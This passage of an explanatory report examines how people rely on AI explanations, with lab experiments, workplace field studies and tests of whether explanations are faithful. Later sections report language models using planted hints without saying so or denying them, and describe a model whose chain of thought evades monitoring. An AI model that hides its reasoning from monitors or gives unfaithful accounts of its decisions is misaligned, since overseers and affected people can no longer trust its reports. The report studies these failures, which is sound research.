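Participants used 73% of the AI's right verdicts and 36% of its wrong ones, and the type of explanation made no significant difference to how often they used a verdict. If the correct choice was to use a right verdict and to do more research after a wrong one, all three groups chose correctly about 68% to 70% of the time. The study could have missed a small effect, because Warren and colleagues chose a sample large enough to detect only medium ones.

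Participants were less likely to check all the evidence when they had an explanation. Without one, 83% opened both documents for every claim, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that had one. Some people evidently used the explanation as a summary and read less of the evidence, but their choices were not measurably worse. This was reasonable as long as the explanation was sound, and participants said they could sometimes spot errors in the AI's logic by reading it.

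Warren and colleagues note that in earlier studies with links to outside sources, relatively few people clicked on them. Their own participants had the documents in the same window, and all but three opened at least one. This fits the idea that people check more when checking takes less effort, but a comparison between separate studies is weak evidence. Every participant also had access to the documents, so the experiment couldn't measure how much the documents improved decisions.

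The experiment is also a chapter of a doctoral thesis by one of its researchers, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026). Sun distinguishes an explanation's plausibility (whether people find it coherent and understandable) from its utility (whether it helps them achieve a goal). The fact-checkers' responses illustrate the difference, since they rated explanations of the verdict as more useful than a bare restatement of it, but these explanations did not significantly change how often they used the verdict.

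### From online participants to professionals

Most of these participants had little at stake and no special expertise. Lay people took part in 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, and in nearly half of the studies the task was unrelated to the participants' expertise. Seven studies used a simulated AI. Such experiments are good for isolating the effect of an explanation, but a loan officer has more expertise and more at stake, which could change the result.

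An experienced officer may be better than the model at the cases it gets wrong. Suppose she follows 76 of the 80 right recommendations in the earlier example and only 4 of the 20 wrong ones. She makes 76 + 16 = 92 correct decisions. If persuasive explanations led her to accept every recommendation, she would make only 80, while a novice who did the same might improve from 68 to 80. An online experiment with novices could therefore show a benefit from explanations that would make an expert less accurate.

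Experts may also get more from an explanation, since they know which of its claims to doubt. The evidence is too limited to say which effect is stronger. In the used-car experiment, people who knew more about cars rejected wrong advice more often. But Mishra and colleagues also cite a clinical imaging study in which more detailed AI output helped the less experienced people most. Raees and Papangelis list one study in which domain knowledge reduced appropriate reliance.

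Higher stakes should encourage checking, if the results with larger payments for correct answers apply outside the laboratory. But the effect may depend on who is harmed by a mistake. When a loan officer wrongly refuses an applicant, the applicant loses the loan, but the officer may lose nothing unless someone reviews her decisions. If she also has a queue of applications to finish, she may check less carefully than an online participant who has set aside half an hour for the task.

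Participants in the experiments by Bansal and by Marusich found out after every answer whether they had been right, which gave them a chance to discover when the AI was unreliable. A loan officer learns less from her mistakes, because she may wait years to find out whether a borrower repays and never finds out whether an applicant she refused would have repaid.

Finally, the AI was often wrong in these experiments, about 16% of the time on the beer and book reviews and half the time in the fact-checking study. If the bank's model were wrong in only 2% of cases, the check that was worth 6 minutes in the earlier calculation would be worth 36 seconds. The officer might then sensibly stop checking routine applications, even with good explanations, and would probably miss the few that the model got wrong.

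## Observations of AI tools in use at work

Experiments with online participants also leave out the workplace, where a loan officer can consult colleagues and her manager may ask why she overruled the model. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) argues that researchers need to spend time in a workplace to see how organisational pressure, lack of time and limited resources affect decisions.

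Three field studies examined AI tools in use at work. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, followed radiologists at an American teaching hospital. Sendak, Futoma and colleagues (2019), in *The Human Body is a Black Box*, describe how Duke University's hospital introduced a tool that warns of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, watched the staff of a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect.

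| Place | Fieldwork | What the tool showed |
|---|---|---|
| Three radiology departments of one hospital | 10 months from January 2019, with over 500 hours of observation of 40 radiologists and 33 interviews | Marks on a scan, or a bone age |
| Duke's emergency department | Over 30 hours of observation and 27 interviews, during a project of two and a half years | A patient's risk of sepsis |
| Hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania | Two visits within two weeks, with about 37.5 hours of observation and interviews with 13 workers | A score from 1 to 20 |

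None of these tools explained its output, so the studies show how professionals manage without explanations but can't show how much good ones would have helped. None of the tools used a language model either, so nobody received a fluent written explanation like those in the experiment by Truss and colleagues.

### Radiologists and three kinds of scan

The radiologists first reached their own judgement and then looked at the tool's result. In all three departments, the result differed from their judgement in most cases. Published research rated the two cancer tools about as good as radiologists at detecting cancer. In over 95% of test cases, the bone age tool agreed with radiologists on whether a child's bone age was normal.

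A chest radiologist searches a CT scan for nodules, small white spots that may be cancer. A scan can contain hundreds of similar spots that are only blood vessels or bone, and a rib may hide a real nodule. The lung tool circled areas that it classified as nodules. To check each circled spot, the radiologist zoomed in, followed it through the neighbouring images to see if it continued like a blood vessel, changed the contrast and compared it with older scans. In one case the tool marked three areas that a radiologist had not marked. After examining them, he rejected one and added the other two to his diagnosis.

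Lebovitz and colleagues call this checking "AI interrogation". The chest radiologists did it regularly, and often changed their diagnoses as a result. They had their own reason for accepting or rejecting each mark, but never learned why the tool had made it. One dismissed two marks as pieces of bone that can look like nodules. He could not know whether the bone had triggered the tool, but he had to answer for the diagnosis, and his own reading of the scan was enough for that.

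Breast radiologists mostly dismissed their AI tool's marks after a brief look. "It's not worth my time to evaluate it," one said. Each radiologist assessed over 100 patients a day, spending less than three minutes on each on average. They found it hard to spot abnormal tissue and harder to decide whether it was malignant, which depended on earlier scans, family history and much else. The tool outlined tissue it had classified as malignant but gave no reasons that they could weigh against this other evidence.

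In the third department, radiologists estimated the maturity of children's bones by comparing an X-ray of the hand with standard images in a textbook, one for each year of age. The tool gave answers such as 11 years and 8 months, more precise than the radiologists' method allowed. When one radiologist judged a boy to be between 8 and 9 and the tool put him close to 10, she looked at the same X-ray and textbook again, learned nothing new and kept her estimate. She said that if someone asked her how she knew a result like the tool's, she would have no answer.

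Lebovitz and colleagues suggest three reasons why only the chest radiologists made regular use of their tool: it reduced their uncertainty, they had more time, and CT scans gave them more to check it against. This fits the theory of Vasconcelos and colleagues that people check advice when checking is worth the effort. But the departments differed in all three respects, so the study can't separate their effects.

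The study also can't show which department used its tool best, because the researchers lacked full information on patients' later health. In one case, a radiologist called a patient back over a spot the tool had not marked, and a colleague judged the new images benign. Following the tool might have spared the patient the extra tests, but the spot could still have turned out to be cancer.

The hospital's head of AI research thought users needed no explanation as long as a tool performed well. Lebovitz and colleagues reply that good published results did not persuade these radiologists to accept the tool's answers. "At the end of the day, you're still responsible," one radiologist said. This is good evidence that accuracy figures alone were not enough for them, but it doesn't show that an explanation would have been enough.

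Eric Topol and Pranav Rajpurkar propose giving radiologists and AI clearly separate roles, according to RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025). Radiologists would then have fewer disagreements with AI to resolve, but someone would still have to be accountable for the AI's share of the work.

### Sepsis Watch at Duke

Sendak and colleagues deliberately did not explain their sepsis model's outputs to users, because experts often disagree about who has sepsis, the illness is poorly understood, and the model was too complex for users to follow. They point out that doctors rely on laboratory tests they don't fully understand, because regulation ensures that the tests are reliable. London makes a similar point about aspirin.

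A warning from the tool, called Sepsis Watch, led to a decision in these steps:

1. Every hour, the model calculated each patient's risk of sepsis. Patients above 60% appeared in red on a tablet, which a specially trained nurse checked regularly.
2. The nurse opened the patient's medical record and read through it.
3. She telephoned the emergency doctor in charge of the patient, who did not see the tablet, and told him the level of risk.
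4. The doctor decided whether to treat the patient for sepsis. The nurse was not allowed to make the diagnosis.
5. If he chose treatment, the nurse used the tablet to make sure that staff completed every step.

The nurses added the second step, which nobody had planned, because they expected the doctors to ask questions that a risk category did not answer. In effect, the nurse gave the doctor an explanation about the patient. She might mention a fever and falling blood pressure even when the model had responded mainly to something else. The doctor needed to know whether the patient required treatment, and the patient's record was more useful for that than the model's reasoning. Sendak and colleagues conclude that the clinical decision needed an explanation but the model's output did not, and that linking the two took considerable work.

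The team behind Duke's sepsis model built trust in ways other than explaining its scores. Clinicians helped to choose the data and set the threshold for a warning. The team tested the model on Duke's own patients, including six months of later emergency visits. In these tests, it ranked a patient who developed sepsis above one who did not about 94% of the time. For three months before the launch, four clinicians who had helped design the system tried it out. Nurses then received individual training, and a committee of managers and clinicians met monthly to deal with complaints. A one-page sheet for staff described the model's purpose, warned against using it in intensive care without further tests, and stated that it could not give reasons for a high score.

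Despite the good ranking, only about 20% of warnings at the 60% threshold were correct, because most patients don't have sepsis. A doctor who trusted the tool appropriately would therefore reject most of these warnings after checking them. Sendak and colleagues write that staff may have overestimated the model at first and adjusted with experience. An earlier warning system at the hospital had produced over 100 alerts a day for some patients, and staff had cancelled 86% of its notifications. A nurse screened the new tool's warnings to keep this from happening again.

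The project also made its developers answerable. They registered a clinical trial in advance, set targets, discussed switching the system off if it missed them, and accepted oversight by a safety board. This comes close to accountability in Bovens's sense, because other people could judge the whole project.

Sendak and colleagues built and evaluated the tool themselves, although an independently funded anthropologist carried out the observations and interviews. Their paper appeared before the trial had results, so it shows that staff used an unexplained tool but not that patients benefited. It also can't show that explanations would have been useless, since there was no similar department with explanations for comparison.

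*Critical Engagement* (2025) argues that doctors should be able to understand how a model reaches its recommendations so that they can question their own judgement and improve their practice. Sepsis Watch was not designed for this kind of learning. Duke instead taught doctors about sepsis through monthly discussions of individual cases, including treatment failures.

### A screening score in Allegheny County

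The hotline in Allegheny County has used a risk score since 2016. *Predictive Risk Algorithms* (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024) says the model estimates the probability that a judge will order a child removed from home within two years.

When someone reports a concern, a call screener takes the details, searches public records and runs the tool. The tool displays either a score or a message that the case requires investigation, without any reasons. The screener recommends whether to investigate, and a supervisor decides. A supervisor who wants to dismiss a case with a score of 18 or more must override the tool and explain why in writing.

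Workers described one case in which the score seemed too high because the calculation included the child's father. The screener knew that he was in jail and had no contact with the child. The workers saw no other sign of immediate danger and overrode the score. In an earlier analysis of the county's records, Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues had found that workers could often correct mistaken scores, but the researchers could only guess how. Kawakami and colleagues saw workers correct scores using information that the model lacked, such as why a caller was making a report. Some workers suspected that parents in custody disputes were reporting each other repeatedly and driving up the score.

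The county published documents about the model but deliberately told its own workers little, because it feared they would manipulate the inputs. The workers still tried to learn how the tool behaved. They bet on what a score would be, discussed surprising scores with colleagues, and sometimes ran the tool with and without a particular relative to see what changed. Most of their conclusions were roughly right, but not all. They believed that reports involving more people received higher scores, which was true for parents and alleged perpetrators, but more children lowered the score. One supervisor saw a score fall from 14 to 7 with no apparent change in the inputs. Such surprises led some workers to distrust the tool.

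An analytics team held monthly meetings to review how often workers overrode the AI tool, and several workers believed there was an unspoken limit on overrides. One said you don't want "to be accused of not using the tool". Some therefore accepted high scores against their own judgement, so following the tool did not show that they trusted it.

Workers who gave in to this pressure faced complaints about unnecessary cases from the caseworkers, who carried out the investigations but did not see the score. Several hotline workers wanted the tool to help them justify such decisions to the people affected. *A Human-Centered Review of the Algorithms used within the U.S. Child Welfare* (2020) likewise reports that workers who use algorithms every day stress the need to explain them to each other and to policymakers.

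The county required workers to give written reasons when they overrode the tool. This was supposed to make them reflect and to collect their criticism of the tool, but workers found it tedious and rarely received useful answers from the county. One complained that the replies only explained why the score had been right.

Watching workers use the tool can't show whether it makes decisions fairer. Some workers thought it gave higher scores to families from disadvantaged racial groups. Katherine Rittenhouse's study of the tool's introduction, accepted for publication in May 2026, found that it reduced the differences between Black and white children in investigations and removals from home. Both can be true, because scores can differ between groups even if decisions differ less than they did before the tool. The study measures the tool's effect as workers used it, including their overrides,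 and doesn't show whether giving reasons with the score would have worked better.

### When explanations don't fit the task

Adding explanations to tools like these would not necessarily solve the problem. *Reimagining explainability in expert contexts*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Edinburgh (Simkute, 2024), reviewed research on experts who work with AI and found that they reject explanations as too technical, or as irrelevant to their task or field. This is a broad conclusion from studies of very different jobs, and it doesn't indicate how often each complaint occurs.

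The three workplaces suggest that an explanation may be relevant when it answers a question its users have. Radiologists assessing bone age wanted to know whether the tool was using the wrist, because they gave the wrist less weight than the fingers and might have disagreed with the tool if it was. Lebovitz and colleagues learned that the underlying algorithm could produce a map of the areas that mattered most, but the hospital had not installed this feature. Such a map would have answered the radiologists' question. It would have been less useful to the chest radiologists, who could already see where the tool had found something and wanted to know why it had marked one spot and ignored another.

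In Allegheny County, one screener asked for the three factors that most influenced a score. Such a list might have exposed the mistake about the father in jail. But many workers were deciding whether a child was safe now, while the score predicted whether the child would be removed from home within two years. Even a faithful explanation of why the model predicted removal could therefore leave them without a reason to investigate immediately.

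This supports the advice of Mueller and colleagues to study the work before designing an explanation. It gives weaker support to their assumption that explanation leads to understanding, and understanding to appropriate reliance. Duke's team involved users early and trained them thoroughly, as Mueller and colleagues recommend, but did not explain the model to them. If the tool did help patients, the early involvement and training might be the reason.

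Simkute's thesis also places explanation later in the process. After a study of scientists and AI developers, Simkute recommends that experts first get support with a new system, proper training and regular contact with its developers, and that explanations build on these. An officer who doesn't know what a credit model is for, or whom to call when it seems wrong, will probably gain little from a chart of importance weights.

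### Other sources of trust

Training, colleagues and a sense of control can lead people to trust a system without an explanation, but that trust may be unjustified too. Simkute describes an experiment by Jürgen Sauer and colleagues in which people trained on one automated system, then used another that missed or misdiagnosed faults. Those whose training system had failed to detect faults were more likely to trust the later system too much and make errors. Those whose training system had detected and reported its faults did not have this problem.

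Control can mislead people in a similar way. Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues found that people were more willing to use an algorithm's forecasts if they could adjust them, even slightly. In a study by Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues, people were happier with a social media feed when it had settings they could adjust, even if the settings did nothing. Colleagues can also pass on mistakes, as the hotline workers' shared beliefs about family size show.

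Testing a tool on local cases measures how often it is right for the people it will affect. The results can go out of date when patients or record-keeping change, so Duke's team kept a large screen in its office showing the model's current output. The results are also averages, so a doctor can't use them to work out whether a particular warning is one of the 20% that are correct.

To reject a warning, a doctor needs other information about the patient and the freedom to act on it. Doctors at Duke could reject a warning during the telephone call about it. Supervisors in Allegheny County could also reject a high score, but they had to write a justification and might expect the analytics team to count the rejection against them.

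## Tests of whether explanations match the system

The supervisors in Allegheny County saw a score but no reasons for it. Reasons would have helped them answer for a decision only if those reasons accurately reflected how the system produced the score.

People can trust a system whose explanations are unfaithful. Nearly everyone who got empty explanations from the diet app trusted it. But people need faithful explanations to judge responsibility soundly. Suppose a bank writes to an applicant that it refused him because of a missed payment, when the model actually based the refusal on his postcode. He may believe the letter and blame himself, and a regulator who relies on it won't ask who let the model use postcodes.

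### Changing an input

To test an explanation, researchers usually change one input, run the system again and see whether the output and the stated reason change together.

| | Explanation cites the input | Explanation doesn't cite it |
|---|---|---|
| **Output changes** | Consistent with a faithful explanation | Leaves out something that mattered |
| **Output stays the same** | May cite something irrelevant | Consistent with a faithful explanation |

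The bottom left cell is hard to interpret. Deleting the hypothetical applicant's missed payment would not get him the loan, but the missed payment still counts against him because it raises the income he needs to qualify. The bank could therefore truthfully cite it as a reason for refusing him.

Tests on language models mostly use cases where the output changed, so they can show that an explanation omits a factor that affected the output, but not that it cites a factor that had no effect.

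### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Researchers have come to doubt that a language model's reasoning trace, also called its chain of thought, records how the model reached its answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes a 2023 study in which Turpin and colleagues put misleading cues into prompts, for example by attributing an answer to an authority figure. The cues shifted the models' answers but didn't appear in their written reasoning.

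Chen and colleagues ran a larger test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). According to Young, they planted six kinds of hint in multiple-choice questions and tested two models trained to reason at length. When a hint had changed the answer, the reasoning trace mentioned it in 25% of cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a detailed trace is not necessarily more faithful. Training that rewarded correct answers made the traces only modestly more faithful before the gains levelled off. When training made the models use hints more often, their traces still mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

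*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes a worse failure from earlier research, in which some reasoning models wrote that they saw no hints in the question even though they had demonstrably used one.

Young tested 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 questions and the same six kinds of hint:

1. Each model answered the question without a hint.
2. It answered again with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer.
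3. Young kept the cases in which the model had switched to the hinted answer.
4. Another language model judged whether the reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint.

One kind of hint only reordered the answers and rarely worked, so Young left it out of the main comparison. The other five kinds changed 10,276 answers, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 7,161 of these cases (69.7%). The rate depended on the kind of hint and on the model, ranging from 39.7% for the worst model to 89.9% for the best.

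| What the hint claimed | Cases in which the reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| Data tags attached to the question give this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

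The professor's opinion is the closest to a decision shared between a person and an AI system. Suppose a loan officer tells a language model that she is inclined to refuse an application. Her remark tips the model towards recommending refusal, but its explanation cites only the applicant's income. She may then take the recommendation as independent support for her view.

The percentages depend heavily on the method, so they are not fixed properties of a model. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints in 74.8% of Young's cases, almost twice the rate that Chen and colleagues had found. Young suggests the rate was higher because the hints were more explicit, the judge was more lenient and the model may have changed. A second way of classifying the same traces raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%. It is safer to conclude only that every model sometimes omitted a hint that had changed its answer.

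Young also searched for words related to the hints and found them in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, a model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suggests that models suppress what they have recognised, but a keyword search can't establish this, since a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway. Someone who reads only the final answer usually won't learn about the hint.

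### Loan decisions by language models

Models also give unfaithful reasons when no artificial hints have been planted. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for contradictions in models' answers to ordinary questions. A model might say yes when asked whether one applicant is a better risk than another, say yes again when asked the reverse, and argue plausibly for both answers. The paper found that models trained to reason at length were generally more faithful, but still gave some unfaithful reasons.

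Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, tested seven language models on decisions about loans, job interviews and university admissions. For each task, a language model read 30 applications and proposed factors that might affect the decision, such as gender or writing style. The researchers then had a model write two versions of each application, meant to differ only in one factor. They counted the factor as unstated if it shifted decisions significantly in one direction and the reasoning cited it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision flipped. They measured the size of the shift as a difference in approval rates:

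shift = (approved only in version A − approved only in version B) / number of pairs

In the loan task, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than others. Across 2,500 pairs, that is about 92 more decisions flipped in their favour than against them. The model cited religion in its reasoning in only 12.4% of the flipped cases. In one pair, it treated a debt-to-income ratio as insurmountable in one version and as outweighed by the applicant's other strengths in the other. A loan officer who saw only one of these explanations would have had little reason to suspect that religion played a part.

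Other unstated factors had effects of similar size. Three models favoured loan applicants with better English, by 2.1 to 4.8 points. Two favoured formal writing, and five slightly favoured women.

Arcuschin and colleagues call any such systematic shift a bias, without claiming that it is unfair. The two versions of an application may also have differed in unintended ways. A quality check removed 42% of the proposed factors for this reason, but probably missed some. The method did well when the researchers gave one model biases to find. It detected 34 of the 40 biases they told the model to hide, and correctly excluded all 40 they told it to state.

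The test is lenient in counting a factor as stated even if it is dismissed in the reasoning. For example, the model Grok 4.1 Fast produced reasoning in which applicants' demographic details were "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". If such a detail did change the decision, that explanation would be false, which is arguably worse than not mentioning the detail.

### Incomplete or unfaithful

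Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that omitting a hint doesn't prove an explanation unfaithful. A readable explanation has to leave out most of what happens inside a model, so it may be incomplete without being false.

They first repeated the hint test on three small models, and the test classified at least 80% of the traces as unfaithful. They then replaced those traces with three dots and asked for the answer again. In many settings the answer changed in more than 20% of cases, and for one combination of model and hint it changed in 60%. In these cases the model had evidently used the trace to reach its answer, even though the trace didn't mention the hint. They also found that a trace that doesn't mention the hint can pass on part of its influence. For example, a professor's opinion might lead a model to argue for an option, and the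 argument might then lead it to choose that option, but a reader of the trace would see only the argument.

Zaman and Srivastava also generated many explanations for each question and calculated the chance that at least one of k would mention the hint. For one model given the professor's opinion, this chance rose to nearly 90% with 16 explanations. They take this as a sign that the explanations were incomplete, because the model could mention the hint but often didn't.

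This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a model that mentions the hint in only 13% of its explanations has about an 89% chance (1 − 0.87¹⁶) of mentioning it in at least one of 16, and a refused applicant gets only one. For the other two models, the chance of at least one mention stayed below 50%, and for two other kinds of hint, extra explanations made little difference.

Still, the objection limits what hint tests can prove, because an explanation that leaves out the hint may be right about everything it includes. But when people are judging responsibility, an omission can be as misleading as a falsehood. If the officer's remark changed the recommendation, an explanation that lists only true facts about the applicant's income hides the officer's part in the decision.

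### Monitoring in late 2026

Developers also read reasoning traces to catch misconduct by their models, and this may be getting harder. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what its chain of thought contains and is less likely to include incriminating information. OpenAI bases this largely on tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It also found Astra less likely overall to break safety and security rules. It concluded that developers also need checks that don't depend on reading the reasoning.

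Fortune (2026) reported that several AI safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent set by one of its design techniques. They feared other companies would take the technique further and eventually build models whose reasoning is completely opaque to people.

A trace can be useful for monitoring without fully explaining a decision, since a monitor only needs it to show signs of trouble. OpenAI's findings therefore don't show how faithfully Astra would explain an ordinary loan decision. But the more control a model has over its trace, the less a reader can assume that the trace records how the model reached its answer.

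### Several true explanations of one refusal

A true explanation may be only one of several. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) points out that an applicant refused a loan could often get it in more than one way, and suggests that several different counterfactual explanations may help him more than a single one.

The hypothetical applicant would get his loan if his income rose to 6.5, or if it rose to 5 and his file showed no missed payment. Both explanations are true, but a bank that wants him to apply again might give him the first, while one that wants him to blame himself might prefer the second because it mentions the missed payment.

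Fernández-Loría and colleagues don't think this is necessarily a problem, because a designer can rank the explanations by relevance. But the bank may not rank them by relevance to the applicant.

In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) therefore distinguish cases where those giving and receiving an explanation want the same thing from cases where their interests conflict. Engineers looking for a fault want the most informative explanation, and to a degree so do a company and the doctors who use its diagnostic tool. But a bank that expects a refused applicant to challenge its decision has a reason to choose the explanation that is hardest to contest. Real models may use hundreds of inputs, which gives the bank far more explanations to choose from than the two in the example.

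Bordt and colleagues conclude that explanations of single decisions, generated afterwards by a separate method, are "pointless or even harmful" when interests conflict. This is too strong for a counterfactual explanation that the applicant can act on. If he raises his income to 6.5 and the bank refuses him again, he has evidence that the explanation was wrong or the bank has changed its model. Their conclusion is more convincing for hidden discrimination, because he would need to know about the explanations the bank didn't choose to detect it.

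American law limits a lender's choice of which reasons to give a credit applicant, but doesn't remove it. The CFPB's official interpretation of Regulation B says that the stated reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored" by the lender. It also says that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant, though it doesn't set a fixed number. A lender that uses hundreds of inputs therefore has to leave most of them out of its explanation, and different methods may rank the inputs differently.

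### Seven faults

Martens and colleagues list seven ways in which an explanation can be bad and illustrate each with an example from lending.

| Fault | Example |
|---|---|
| Unfaithful | The explanation cites stable employment, which the model doesn't use |
| Irrelevant | It cites every available input, though most had no effect |
| Unstable | Running SHAP twice on the same case produces two different sets of important inputs |
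| Incoherent | An applicant with no technical training receives SHAP values |
| Revealing | It tells the applicant that an income above $3,000 would have been enough, which discloses the bank's threshold |
| Unnecessary | It lists 100 important inputs, when $200 more income would have got the applicant the loan |
| Cherry-picked | It gives one way to get the loan and hides another that involves gender |

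In the last example, the bank tells a woman that she would have got the loan if she had an income above $3,000, had been in her job ten years longer and had asked for $100,000 less. It deliberately doesn't tell her that she would also have got it if she were a man. Both statements are true of the model, so checking the one she received would not reveal the omission. Many countries prohibit the use of gender in credit decisions, so the bank has hidden the fact that matters most for judging its conduct.

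Martens and colleagues give a similar example about responsibility. After an accident, the maker of a self-driving car blames the road and human error, which both contributed, but doesn't mention that the car braked late. More generally, a company can make an unfair model's explanations look fair.

The examples are invented, and the list doesn't show how common each fault is. Whether something is a fault can also depend on whose interests count. The "revealing" explanation discloses something the bank would like to keep secret, but it also gives the applicant exactly the information he needs.

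### What a partial explanation is good for

A partial or simplified explanation can be useful to the person who receives it. An applicant who wants to know how to get a loan next time needs one true counterfactual explanation that he can act on, and a complete description of the model might only get in his way. An officer deciding which form entry to check can manage with the two or three inputs that mattered most. Someone learning roughly how a system behaves can use a simplified account, as long as she knows where it stops being accurate. If the aim is only to get people to accept a system, even an empty explanation may be enough.

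A short list of accurate reasons can satisfy the American legal rule, but a single counterfactual explanation may not be enough for the European Court of Justice.

Partial explanations are least suitable for detecting discrimination or assigning responsibility, because the missing part may be the part that matters, and the party under suspicion often chooses what to leave out. The woman in the example could use the bank's explanation to plan her next application, but she couldn't learn from it that the bank had discriminated against her. Bordt and colleagues suggest that testing the decisions directly is usually better in such cases. A regulator with access to the model could change the gender on her application and check whether the decision changes, much as Doshi-Velez and Kortz suggest for race.
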